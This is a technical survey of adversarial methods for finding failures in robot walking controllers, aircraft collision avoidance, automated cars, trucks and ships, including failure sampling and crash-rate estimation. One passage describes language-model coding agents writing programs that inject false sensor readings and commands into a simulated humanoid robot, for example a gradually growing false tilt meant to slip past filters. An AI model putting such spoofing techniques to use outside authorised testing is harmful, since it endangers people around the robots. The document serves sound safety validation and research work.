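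The standard tests do not time pushes to the robot's movements. The adversary receives the joint angles and can choose a new force at every control step, so it can time its pushes to the gait. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes signs of such timing in attacks on the observations of two simulated quadrupeds, one of them an ANYmal. Both robots fell within about two seconds, and the attacks followed a regular rhythm that may match the robots' steps.

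To test whether people could also find the weakness, Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack the simple controller, using joysticks to set the pushes and the sideways and turning commands. Each had five minutes after learning the controls, and three succeeded. Against those three, the robot survived for an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds. An adversary that had no access to the joint angles and was limited to five changes per second needed 1.38 seconds.

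The comparison somewhat favors the adversary, since it trained for a long time in simulation and the volunteers had only five minutes. Still, engineers often look for weaknesses by pushing a robot around for a while, and 97 of the 100 volunteers would have believed that this controller was stable.

For the competition controller, the researchers first limited the attacks to false orientations and changing commands, because they could not accurately reproduce simulated forces on hardware. With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance both in simulation and on the real ANYmal, which the researchers stopped just before it hit the ground. When they scaled the errors down to 2 degrees, the robot stayed up in both.

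Two degrees is not a proven safe limit, though, because Shi and colleagues reduced an existing attack instead of training a new adversary under the smaller limit. The best 2-degree attack may be quite different from a weaker copy of the best 3-degree attack.

They also call the risk of such failures in operation "non-negligible", because real errors reach nearly the same size. This claim is harder to support, because the fall needed a particular sequence of errors together with a particular sequence of commands, and the measured errors are similar to that sequence only in size. The hardware test shows that the failure is physically possible, but not how often it would happen.

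### What a narrower search would have missed

Shi and colleagues repeated the attack on the competition controller with every combination of three channels, which were commands, orientation errors and pushes. No channel caused a fall alone, but any two together did, as did all three.

Suppose, for example, that two separate sources each contribute a disturbance of up to 0.2 to the one-dimensional system. Every state with |x| ≤ 0.8 is safe against either source alone. Together the disturbances can reach 0.4, which shrinks the safe set to |x| ≤ 0.6. An engineer who tested the sources one at a time would approve x = 0.7, although the two together can force a failure from there in four steps.

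Smoothing the commands might stop the first hardware attack, which relied on changing them, but it would not prevent every fall. Orientation errors and pushes together made the robot fall even when the attack did not use the commands.

The choice of reward mattered just as much. Many adversarial methods, including the 2017 one by Pinto and colleagues, give the adversary the controller's own reward with the sign reversed. Shi and colleagues tried this and several reduced versions of their reward:

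| Adversary's reward | Training rounds until it settled | Caused falls |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 240 | Yes |
| Controller's reward with the sign reversed | 320 | No |
| Without the −1 per step | 280 | No |
| Without the terms for tipping and shaking | 650 | Yes |
| Without the torque term | 720 | Yes |

A walking controller's reward mostly measures how well the robot walks, with penalties for missing the requested speed or using too much torque. A fall ends the run and stops the penalties. Suppose a staggering robot scores −0.5 per step. Its total is −250 if it staggers for 500 steps, but only −25 if it falls after 50. An adversary that minimizes the controller's reward will therefore make the robot walk badly without falling.

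Both unsuccessful versions converged about as quickly as the full one. An engineer watching the training curve would have seen a normal, finished run and could have concluded that the controller was safe.

Reversing the sign of the controller's reward can work when that reward has a different form. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, attacked another simulated ANYmal, whose reward was mostly its forward speed. The undisturbed robot scored 0.975 on average, so every step it stayed up added to its total, and a fall lost it the reward from the rest of the run. Their adversary used the reversed reward and made the robot fall in 4 of 10 runs on flat ground, while random noise of the same size never did. The sign of the reward probably explains part of the difference from the ETH result. But this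 adversary could also alter all 34 numbers in the robot's state, including the joint angles, so it had far more ways to cause a fall.

A successful search can miss failures too. Shi and colleagues found that each training run tended to settle on one strategy, although a controller can have several weaknesses. By changing the reward weights, they obtained different failures:

- With the fall weights, the robot fell over.
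- With only the −1 per step, its torso hit a front leg.
- With the torque weight raised to 20 and the terms for tipping and shaking removed, a knee motor exceeded its torque limit.

Terrain also changed the adversary's strategy. Near stairs, an adversary given the terrain heights turned the robot towards the edge and then used the stairs to make it fall. On flat ground, it attacked without turning the robot first.

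This search works only for kinds of failure that researchers have thought of, because they have to express each one in a reward. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't guaranteed to find all of a controller's weaknesses.

The attack can also work on controllers that aren't neural networks. In simulation, it succeeded against a model-predictive controller for the Unitree A1 that plans the robot's steps from equations of motion. The attack used the same channels and limits as in the hardware test.

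### Retraining and attacking again

Engineers can use a successful attack to repair the controller. They resume training from the existing networks with the same reward, but in some runs the learned adversary replaces the random disturbances. For the competition controller, Shi and colleagues gave each run a 5% chance of an attack. The adversary makes robots fall so easily that frequent attacks could teach the controller to move too cautiously.

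A demonstration with the simple controller shows why retraining a controller against one attack may not be enough. The researchers first allowed sideways pushes in only one direction, and the adversary learned to topple the robot. They then retrained the controller on that attack and trained a new adversary that could push in both directions. The new adversary succeeded mainly with pushes in the direction the first couldn't use. The first search had missed this weakness because it was limited to one direction.

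In a related experiment, the researchers deliberately made a controller weak against pushes from the side by training it with random pushes from the front and back only. The first adversary attacked from one side. After retraining, the controller resisted those pushes but was still weak against pushes from the other side, and a second adversary found that weakness. A second round of retraining improved the controller's resistance on both sides.

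A newly trained adversary failed to topple the retrained competition controller, in simulation or on the real robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. On the robot, an operator added further disturbances during the attack. The retrained controller also recovered on a wet, slippery whiteboard where the original had quickly lost its balance. Retraining changed the controller's average error in following the requested speed by less than 0.01 m/s on four types of terrain.

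The old controller had failed at 3 degrees, so this result at a wider limit is good evidence that the retraining fixed the original weakness. It is much weaker evidence that no other weakness remains. Suppose another weakness is as likely to exist as not, and a training run would find an existing one half the time. After one run that finds nothing, the chance that a weakness remains is still one in three. After five independent runs that find nothing, it is about 3%.

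Runs with the same reward and channels aren't independent, however. In the comparison of rewards, the adversary with the reversed reward settled without making the robot fall, although the full version showed that a fall was possible. Five searches with the reversed reward might well have produced no fall either, and the 3% figure would then have been badly wrong. A convincing re-attack would vary the reward and the channels as well as the random seed. It also helps to plant a known weakness, as in the experiment with sideways pushes, to test whether the search can find it.

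Shi and colleagues also suggest using attacks to compare controllers. They trained one controller without random pushes and another with them, and then retrained the second under attack. For each, they lowered the adversary's force limit until the robot stayed up. The attacked and retrained controller withstood the most force, and the one trained without pushes the least. These results are upper limits on the force each controller can withstand, because a better adversary might topple the robot with less. The ranking also assumes that the three adversaries were about equally good.

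### How often to attack during retraining

Later work gives a better idea of what frequent attacks cost. Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, retrained finished controllers for three simulated walkers while disturbing their joint commands. On a one-legged hopper, where the disturbance applied half the time, the controllers achieved these scores, with 100 for expert performance:

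| Retrained with | Tested without disturbance | Tested with random disturbances | Tested under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 88.5 | 78.5 | 16.7 |
| Random disturbances | 102.5 | 95.8 | 57.4 |
| Attacks | 84.3 | 89.3 | 83.5 |

Retraining under attack gave by far the best protection against attacks, but the hopper did worse in ordinary conditions than after retraining with random disturbances. The gap was smaller for a four-legged walker attacked only 10% of the time, which scored 130.0 without disturbance against 134.2. The two robots also differ in many other ways, so the less frequent attacks may not be the reason.

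Ayabe and colleagues also varied the share during training. When it rose steadily, the hopper's undisturbed score fell from 95.1 after one million steps to 76.5 after three million. When the share rose only while the controller was improving, the final score was 97.5, with about the same protection against attacks. But the score under this second schedule had dropped to 75.0 earlier in training, so some of its final advantage may be luck.

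An attacker can also learn to limit how often it attacks within a run. In *Keep on Going*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) alternately trained an attacker and a controller for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. The attacker receives a small penalty for every step at which it interferes, so it learns to save its attacks for moments when the robot is vulnerable. In one simulated run, it did nothing while the robot crossed flat ground, then attacked briefly as the robot prepared to climb stairs, and the robot fell. When the penalty was too low, the attacker interfered almost constantly and the controller became overcautious, but when it was too high, attacks were too rare for the controller to learn from them.

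The rest of the design closely follows the ANYmal study. The attacker's reward depends on falls and instability, and the same kind of penalty keeps its attacks smooth. But this attacker can interfere with the robot in more ways. *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains that it can alter the joint commands and motor strength, and can also distort the terrain map, which Shi and colleagues did not attack.

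In simulation, the humanoid controllers succeeded in these shares of their runs:

| Controller trained with | Random disturbances | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0% |
| Random disturbances | 94.4% | 0% |
| Learned attacks | 97.4% | 95.7% |

The middle row repeats the ETH result on a two-legged robot. A controller that handled random disturbances well failed every time under attack, although both kinds of disturbance had the same limits. The 95.7% needs more caution because it may come from the attacker that the controller trained with. In that case, a new attacker trained against the finished controller could do better, as one did against the gameplay filter in the previous section.

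The hardware tests don't depend on any attacker. The researchers ran the real robot 20 times with each controller on each of five terrains. The controller trained with attacks succeeded in 90 of its 100 runs, and the one trained with random disturbances succeeded in 64. On stairs, they succeeded in 17 and 9 of 20 runs. This is good evidence that training with attacks helps on real ground, but it measures typical performance, because none of the runs searched for the worst case.

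### Fixed pushes and attackers that write programs

Many researchers still test new walking controllers with disturbances chosen in advance. *ADAPT* (2026) tested a humanoid controller with pushes of 40 newtons, within its training range, and 60 newtons, beyond it. Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026), in *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, tested their quadruped controller on a fixed grid of disturbances, where it survived 77% of the time and a reference controller survived 50%. Such tests are easy to repeat and can show a clear difference between two controllers when the pushes are strong. However, the ANYmal experiments show that they can miss weaker disturbances that cause a fall only when they come in the right sequence.

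*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) uses a method between random pushes and a trained adversary. A neural network with random weights, redrawn for every run, turns the robot's state into disturbing torques. The disturbances therefore depend on what the robot is doing, as an adversary's would, but the network isn't trained to make them harmful. This takes less computation than training an adversary.

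The newest attackers are coding agents based on language models. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had such agents write programs to attack and defend a simulated G1 over eight rounds, while the walking policy stayed fixed. The attacking programs sent false sensor readings and commands through the robot's internal messaging system, and the defending program was meant to filter these out before they reached the policy. After each round, the agents on both sides received their opponents' code and the results.

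The robot had to walk three metres on flat ground. Without a defence, 30 of the 40 attacks stopped it from finishing. The researchers ran each of these 30 attacks three times against the defended robot, which finished in only 11 of the 90 runs.

The defender fixed particular weaknesses, but later attackers adapted to its new checks. By the fourth round, one attacker was feeding the robot a false tilt that grew gradually, so the early readings passed the defender's check. The defender lowered the largest tilt it accepted from 0.35 to 0.22 radians (20 to 13 degrees), and the robot then finished two of its three runs. A later attacker falsified the robot's progress just slowly enough to stay under a speed limit, and another kept its false turning rates below the defender's threshold.

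These attackers represent an intruder who has broken into the robot's software. A false tilt of 13 degrees is more than four times the limit Shi and colleagues set for natural errors, so the falls are weak evidence of how the policy copes with ordinary sensor noise. But the attackers could change their whole method between rounds, whereas a trained adversary can only vary the values in channels the researchers chose. Benaharon and colleagues recommend also testing every new defence against the old attacks, for much the same reason that ISAACS keeps a leaderboard of past adversaries.

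## Aircraft collision avoidance: searching for the most likely failure

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) searches for the failure that is most probable under a model of how pilots fly. The controller stays fixed, as in the attacks on walking robots, but those attacks could use any disturbance within the limits, however improbable the whole sequence was. For aircraft, that freedom makes failures too easy to find. A simulated pilot could swerve towards another aircraft at the last moment, and engineers learn nothing from a collision that no warning system can prevent.

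Researchers used adaptive stress testing (AST) on prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace TCAS, the collision avoidance system already on airliners. Both systems track nearby aircraft and, about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, instruct the pilot to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. In September 2018 the standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor.

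The failure in these tests is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In three large sets of simulated encounters, these failures were 17 to 54 percent less likely with ACAS X than with TCAS. In one set, they occurred about once in 5,700 encounters with ACAS X, so random simulation produces few cases to study.

### From probabilities to rewards

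AST solves this problem:

maximize p(d₀ | x₀) × p(d₁ | x₁) × …, subject to the run ending in the failure set

Here p(d | x) is the probability density of disturbance d in state x. Reinforcement learning adds up rewards instead of multiplying them, so Lee and colleagues take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum without changing which run is best. The adversary receives

- log p(d | x) at every step before the end
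- a fixed bonus, which may be zero, if the run ends in failure
- −m if the run ends without failure, where m is the miss distance, the closest the aircraft came to each other

Suppose a run has ten steps, with one disturbance per step drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The log-probability of a disturbance d is then −d²/2 − 0.92, so only the squares matter when comparing sequences:

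| Ten disturbances | Sum of squares | Total log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| All of one standard deviation | 10 | −14.2 |
| One of five standard deviations, the rest zero | 25 | −21.7 |

The first sequence is about 1,800 times as probable as the second. If the system fails once the disturbances add up to 5, the most probable failure is an even gentler sequence of ten disturbances of 0.5 each.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the likelihood of every other single failure. It is not a bound on the total probability of failure. In the example, every individual sequence is extremely improbable, yet the disturbances add up to 5 or more in about 6 percent of runs. Estimating the total is a separate task, and *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank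 Mixture Proposals* (2025) presents one recent method for it.

The miss distance rewards partial progress, like the terms for tipping and shaking in the ANYmal attack. But the failure bonus must be much larger than −m. Suppose the bonus is zero, the disturbances in a failing run have a total log-probability of −30, and those in a run that misses by 10 metres have a total of −5. The failing run scores −30 and the near miss scores −15, so the adversary would learn to stop just short of failure. Later studies of cars prevent this by subtracting an extra 10,000 or more from every run without a failure.

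### Searching a simulator that hides its state

Lee and colleagues received ACAS X as compiled software with an internal memory that they could not read or set. AST can still test such a system if the simulator has functions to reset to the same starting state, advance by one step, and report whether the run has ended.

Each step takes a random seed, a number that fixes what the simulator's random number generator will produce. The simulator draws the disturbance from its own probability model and returns the disturbance's probability, the miss distance and whether a failure has occurred. All randomness has to come from the seeds so that replaying a list of them recreates a run exactly, including the hidden memory. The search can then return to any earlier point and try different seeds.

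To choose the seeds, Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which stores the lists it has tried as a branching tree and repeats these steps:

1. Starting from the root, follow the branch with the best average score so far, plus a bonus for branches with few visits. Now and then, add a new random seed as a branch.
2. At a point that isn't in the tree yet, finish the run with random seeds.
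3. Use the run's total reward to update the average of every branch along the way, and keep the best run found so far.

The method approaches the best possible run as the number of repetitions grows, but no finite number guarantees it.

Seeds also have no meaningful order. Seed 42 may produce a completely different disturbance from seed 41, so the tree search can't take a promising disturbance and make it slightly stronger. Deep reinforcement learning can make such adjustments because it trains a neural network to output the disturbances themselves. But this requires a simulator that accepts disturbances directly, and the first version for cars also needed access to the simulator's state.

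### Near collisions in simulated airspace

In the ACAS X tests, every aircraft carried the system. Encounters between two aircraft started from positions and speeds that were realistic according to a statistical model fitted to US radar data. The adversary chose the pilots' own manoeuvres (changes in airspeed, turn rate and vertical speed). After ACAS X's first instruction, the pilots kept flying as before for five seconds and then obeyed it perfectly. For later instructions, the delay was usually three seconds. The sensors had no noise.

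The tree search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, using 2,000 repetitions for each encounter. It also found them in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft that started on a circle and flew towards its centre. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none, while the tree search found more as the time increased.

Many of the failures depended on timing. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so one pilot was below the other aircraft when starting the climb that ACAS X had ordered. In several encounters with three aircraft, ACAS X instructed all of them to keep the same vertical speed while they converged. Aircraft coordinate in pairs which one climbs and which one descends. Normally, an aircraft that receives conflicting messages stays level and the others go around it, but here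 all three received conflicting messages. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

Other failures needed very unusual flying, such as a sudden dive towards an aircraft about to pass below. ACAS X could guard against these by warning earlier, but pilots would then get more unnecessary alerts.

The search found no near collision in 82 of the two-aircraft encounters. In each case, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, either none was possible from that starting position or the search missed it.

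### Failures of one system but not the other

Engineers replacing an old system also want to know where the new one does worse. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a differential version of AST, which runs each system in its own simulator with the same seeds. The adversary is rewarded for a failure or a small miss distance with the new system and penalized for either with the old one. Its reward also includes the log-probabilities from both simulators.

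They searched 2,700 encounters in each direction and kept the ten best runs from each:

| Search | Runs with a near collision | Different encounters they came from |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails, TCAS doesn't | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X doesn't | 39 | 22 |

ACAS X tends to warn later than TCAS, which avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast. TCAS failed in one case because it told two aircraft to cross in altitude and then reversed the instruction shortly before they crossed.

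The encounter counts are the better comparison, since ten runs from the same start can be nearly identical. Part of the difference may be luck. Once the two systems give different instructions, the states differ and the same seed can produce different pilot manoeuvres in each simulator. A search over seeds can then pick cases in which the second system had an easier encounter. Still, the large random simulations also favour ACAS X.

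### Cars and pedestrians

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applies the same method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The car follows a standard formula for keeping a safe distance from traffic, modified to brake for pedestrians. The adversary controls how the pedestrians accelerate and the errors in the car's measurements of them.

One scenario revealed a design flaw. The car ignored anyone who hadn't yet stepped onto the road, so it could hit a pedestrian walking at a steady pace from a little further back with almost no disturbance. In the other two scenarios, the pedestrian was to blame.

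The study also compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning. In the first scenario, a single tree search took about 4.9 million simulator steps on average, while the network took 800,000. The published total for tree search is 491 million because it multiplies the average over 100 runs by 100, to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. In the scenario with the design flaw, a single tree search averaged only 18,500 steps, far fewer than the network's 800,000. The network therefore needed fewer steps in the harder scenarios, but its advantage was much smaller than the published totals suggest. It also found collisions with better scores in all three scenarios.

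Instead of the log-probability, Koren and colleagues used −log(1 + M), where M is the number of standard deviations between a disturbance and its expected value. In the ten-step example, this reward penalizes ten disturbances of one standard deviation by 6.9 and a single one of five by only 1.8, which reverses the correct order. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) used −M, which also reverses the order, with penalties of 10 and 5. The reward −M²/2 would match the normal distribution. The collisions in these studies are real failures of the simulated car, but they aren't necessarily the most probable ones under the researchers' pedestrian model.

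Koren and Kochenderfer's main contribution was to search a range of starting conditions at once. Their network takes the starting positions and speeds as input and retains information about its earlier disturbances, so it doesn't need the simulator's state. They divided the starting conditions into 32 regions, and the network found a collision in every one. Its best-scoring collision didn't start at any region's centre, so a search from the 32 centres alone would have missed it.

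Their comparison also shows how often a tree search can miss possible collisions. It found collisions from 21 of the 32 centres, while networks trained separately for each centre found them from 30, so the tree search missed collisions from at least nine centres. A tree search could also have missed collisions in some of the 82 aircraft encounters.

### Collisions that teach nothing

When researchers applied AST to cars, it often found collisions that no driver could have avoided, and it kept finding the same kind of collision. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) changed the reward to address each problem.

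To exclude unavoidable collisions, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for how a vehicle must respond once a situation becomes dangerous. They counted a collision as a failure only if the car broke these rules for more than a chosen share of the run. With the original reward, the car was blameless in the most common type of collision, such as a pedestrian walking into its side as it passed. With the new reward, the car broke the rules in every collision, usually for more than a quarter of the run. In one collision, sensor errors kept the car from braking at all for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

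To avoid repeats, the second reward gives a bonus for failures whose paths differ from those already found. Corso and colleagues tested it with two cars and two pedestrians, asking for 25 failures each time:

| Type of failure | Original reward | With the bonus for different paths |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to a car that has stopped properly | 25 | 15 |
| Front car fails to brake enough for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
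| Rear car gets too close to the front car | 0 | 6 |

The bonus found two types of failure that the original search had missed, though most of the results were still the uninformative type. The bonus compares paths rather than causes, so it treats a pedestrian walking into a stopped car from the left and one walking into it from the right as different failures. The blame rules would remove both, but Corso and colleagues didn't test the two rewards together. The rules also hide any failure that they don't assign to the car, so engineers need to choose them carefully.

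### Searching a cheap simulator first

Accurate simulators of sensors and vehicle physics can take several seconds per step, and a search may need tens of thousands of steps. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first look for a failure in a faster, less accurate simulator and then adapt it to the accurate one. They start the accurate simulator near the end of the sequence that led to the failure, where only a few more disturbances are needed. Once the adversary causes a failure from there, training moves the starting point a few steps earlier, and this repeats until it reaches the beginning of the sequence. If the adversary can't cause a failure from five starting points in a row, the method discards the original failure as an artefact of the faster simulator.

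In four crosswalk tests, this took between 4.7 and 44.1 percent of the accurate-simulator steps that a direct search needed when the adversary's network started from scratch. The reduction was largest, from 135,000 steps to 6,330, when the accurate simulator had a much more detailed perception system. In a final test on NVIDIA's DriveSim, an industrial simulator, the method found a collision in ten hours and 4,060 steps. At that speed, the roughly 45,000 steps of a typical direct search in the simpler tests would have taken more than four days.

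The saving in computation depends on the two simulators having similar failures. If a failure occurs only in the accurate simulator, for example because a camera fails to detect a pedestrian against a bright background, the search has no similar failure from the less accurate simulator to start from. The researchers acknowledge that focusing on the less accurate simulator's failures can make such cases harder to find.

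### Sampling many failures instead of one

A bonus for different paths broadens the search, but the failures it finds still don't reflect how common each kind is. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, instead try to sample failures in proportion to their probability. Their method, DiFS, uses a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise in many small steps.

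DiFS starts with disturbance sequences drawn from the assumed probabilities, simulates them, and records the smallest safety margin in each run. It trains the network to generate sequences that produce a given margin. DiFS then prompts the network with lower margins, simulates the sequences it generates, and trains it again on those that came closest to failure. It repeats this until enough of the generated sequences lead to failure.

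One test used the system that pulls an F-16 fighter up before it hits the ground. Errors in six measurements over 200 steps give 1,200 numbers to choose. Another used a simulated lunar lander. For each, Delecki and colleagues had collected 1,000 failures by random simulation, so they could measure coverage, the share of these known failures with a similar one among the generated runs:

| System | Method | Generated runs that fail | Coverage |
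|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | DiFS | 69% | 98% |
| F-16 | AST | 41% | 0.2% |
| Lunar lander | DiFS | 67% | 88% |
| Lunar lander | AST | 91% | 3% |

Nine out of ten AST runs on the lander ended in failure, but the failures were nearly identical, so a high failure rate can be misleading. Low coverage is expected because AST was designed to find a single failure, but an engineer who repaired only that one would leave most of the others in place. Measuring coverage also requires known failures, and collecting them for the lander took two billion simulations and the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. Nobody could check coverage this way for a system that fails much less often.

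DiFS needs a fixed starting situation. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) removed that restriction for a simulated car crossing an intersection while another vehicle approaches. In the scenario where collisions were rarest, of the four tested, 707 million random simulations produced only 1,028 collisions. There, 21 percent of the diffusion model's samples led to a collision, while an older method that fits a normal distribution to the closest calls found none. The diffusion model covered between 43 and 90 percent of the known failures, depending on the scenario.

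Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) later used both approaches to test the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck from Torc Robotics, in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while the adversary shifts where the truck perceives that vehicle to be.

| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability | Computing cost per collision |
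|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0 | – | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

The log-probabilities are more informative than the percentages, which aren't crash rates for the road. AST is supposed to find the most probable failure, but DiFS found far more probable ones, so AST had failed to do so. The log-probabilities are summed only up to the collision, which can favour runs that end early, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The failures AST found also depended heavily on its training settings. Among settings that produced collisions in more than 90 percent of runs, the average log-probability ranged from about −3,200 to −7,500.

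Avoiding four of the nine collisions that DiFS found would have required harder braking than the truck can manage. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. They also grouped 300 AST collisions by the pattern of their position errors and found three main types. Replaying a typical pattern from these groups caused collisions again, so engineers can investigate a few reproducible cases instead of hundreds of separate runs.

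### When the disturbance probabilities are wrong

Failures found with a wrong probability model are still valid, but the model's errors affect which failures the search finds and which ones engineers repair first.

The most serious error is to give a real disturbance zero probability. In the ACAS X tests, pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay and the aircraft's sensors had no noise, so the search could not find near collisions caused by sensor noise or by a pilot who ignored the instruction. Giving a disturbance too much probability wastes effort. ACAS X alerts pilots to nearby traffic before it gives instructions, which makes sudden manoeuvres less likely, but the simulator left this effect out. Lee and colleagues therefore consider some of the failures they found even less likely than they were in their model.

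Errors in how a model relates successive disturbances are harder to notice. Warner and colleagues chose a normal distribution as an upper bound on the truck's sensor noise, rather than measuring the noise. Its standard deviation along the road is 1 metre plus 2 percent of the distance. They argue that a truck whose sensors meet this requirement should be at least as safe as the simulated one. That is reasonable for the size of the errors, but their model also draws a new, independent error at every step, and a badly calibrated sensor can be wrong in the same direction for a whole drive.

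Suppose that either a single error of five standard deviations or a steady error of one standard deviation over 50 steps would cause a collision. If errors are independent, their squares add up to 25 for the single error and 50 for the steady one, so the single error is about 270,000 times as probable under the model. But if the real sensor keeps one randomly drawn error throughout the run, a steady error at least that large occurs in roughly a third of runs. With the independent-error model, AST would return the rare single error and DiFS would almost never generate the steady one, which engineers most need to fix. They would find the problem if they thought to repeat the search with persistent errors.

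*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applies AST to ships and relies partly on rules about plausible behaviour. The adversary steers several ships towards one with a collision-avoidance system. Earlier versions of AST for ships controlled the other vessel's acceleration directly, which often produced unrealistic steering. This version steers each opposing ship through a series of waypoints. The adversary can choose a new waypoint only after the ship reaches the previous one, and each must bring the ship closer to its destination. The reward also discourages abrupt changes of course. After training on many traffic situations, the adversary worked in different encounters, and the researchers could also make it effective against another version of the collision-avoidance system. The waypoint rule needs no estimate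 of how often ships behave in particular ways, but it prevents the search from finding a collision with a ship that turns back.

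## Automated driving: estimating how often crashes happen

The aircraft and truck searches in the previous section found failures but did not estimate how often they would occur. A manufacturer deciding whether an automated car is safe enough to sell also needs that rate, because every car can crash in some situation. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, put the crash rate for average US drivers at about 1.9 per million miles.

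Rates this low take a great deal of testing to measure. Suppose a car crashes in one of every million simulated runs. After N ordinary runs, the expected number of crashes is k = N/10⁶, and the actual number typically differs from this by about √k. The relative error is therefore about √k/k = 1/√k. Reducing it to 10% takes k = 100 crashes, or N = 10⁸ runs. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact formula N = (1 − μ)/(με²), where μ is the failure rate and ε the relative error. For a failure rate of one in a billion and the same 10% error, N is about 10¹¹ runs.

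### Making crashes frequent and correcting for it

*Importance sampling* needs far fewer runs. An adversary makes other road users behave dangerously more often than they normally would, and each crash then counts for less. The weight of a run x is

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

where p(x) is the run's probability in normal traffic and q(x) is its probability under the adversary. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of all runs that crashed, divided by the total number of runs.

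Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in one run in 100,000, and the car crashes in a tenth of those cases. The true crash rate is one in a million. If the adversary makes the driver cut in dangerously in half of the runs, the car crashes in 5% of runs, and each crash has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. The estimate is 0.05 × 0.00002, which is again one in a million. Reducing the error to 10% now takes about 1,900 runs instead of 100 million.

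In a run with many steps, the weight is the product of one ratio per step. The car's responses and the physics follow the same rules in both kinds of traffic, so their probabilities cancel, and the researchers need only the probabilities of the other road users' actions. If those actions are the only source of chance, the ideal adversary chooses disturbance d in state x with probability

q*(d | x) = p(d | x) × P(crash | x, d) / P(crash | x)

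If braking hard in a given state would make a crash 50 times as likely as it is on average from that state, the ideal adversary brakes hard there 50 times as often as a normal driver. Every run would then end in a crash and have a weight equal to the crash rate, so a single run would give the exact rate. This adversary also produces every kind of crash in its natural proportion, whereas adaptive stress testing looks for the single most likely crash.

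Researchers learn an approximation of the ideal adversary, because the exact formula requires the crash probabilities that the test is supposed to find. In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) update both the estimated failure probabilities and the adversary after every simulated step. On a small grid where an agent had to avoid moving lava, this method took 552 runs to measure a failure rate of about 4 in 1,000, compared with 19,306 ordinary runs.

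Traffic is harder because a run has hundreds of steps, and an adversary that interferes at all of them makes the weights vary widely. Suppose that at each of 200 steps a driver normally chooses with equal probability between two actions that have no effect on crashes, and the adversary chooses them with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. In the cut-in example, this would raise the number of runs needed from 1,900 to about 7 million. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by changing normal traffic only at a few critical moments, so the ratio is exactly 1 at all other steps.

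### Learning from weaker versions of a controller

An adversary needs examples of crashes to learn what causes them, but a good controller rarely crashes. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gets around this by using earlier versions of the controller from training, which fail much more often than the final one. A network trained on those failures predicts from the starting conditions how likely a given version is to fail. The method changes only the starting conditions of a run.

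The experiments used a simulated racing car, where the starting condition was the shape of the track, and a simulated humanoid with 21 joints that had to stay standing from a given posture. After fewer than 300,000 training runs, the typical final humanoid controller fell once in 110,000 runs.

| Task | Car, ordinary runs | Car, with predictor | Humanoid, ordinary runs | Humanoid, with predictor |
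|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure (median) | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the rate to within a factor of 3, with 95% confidence | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

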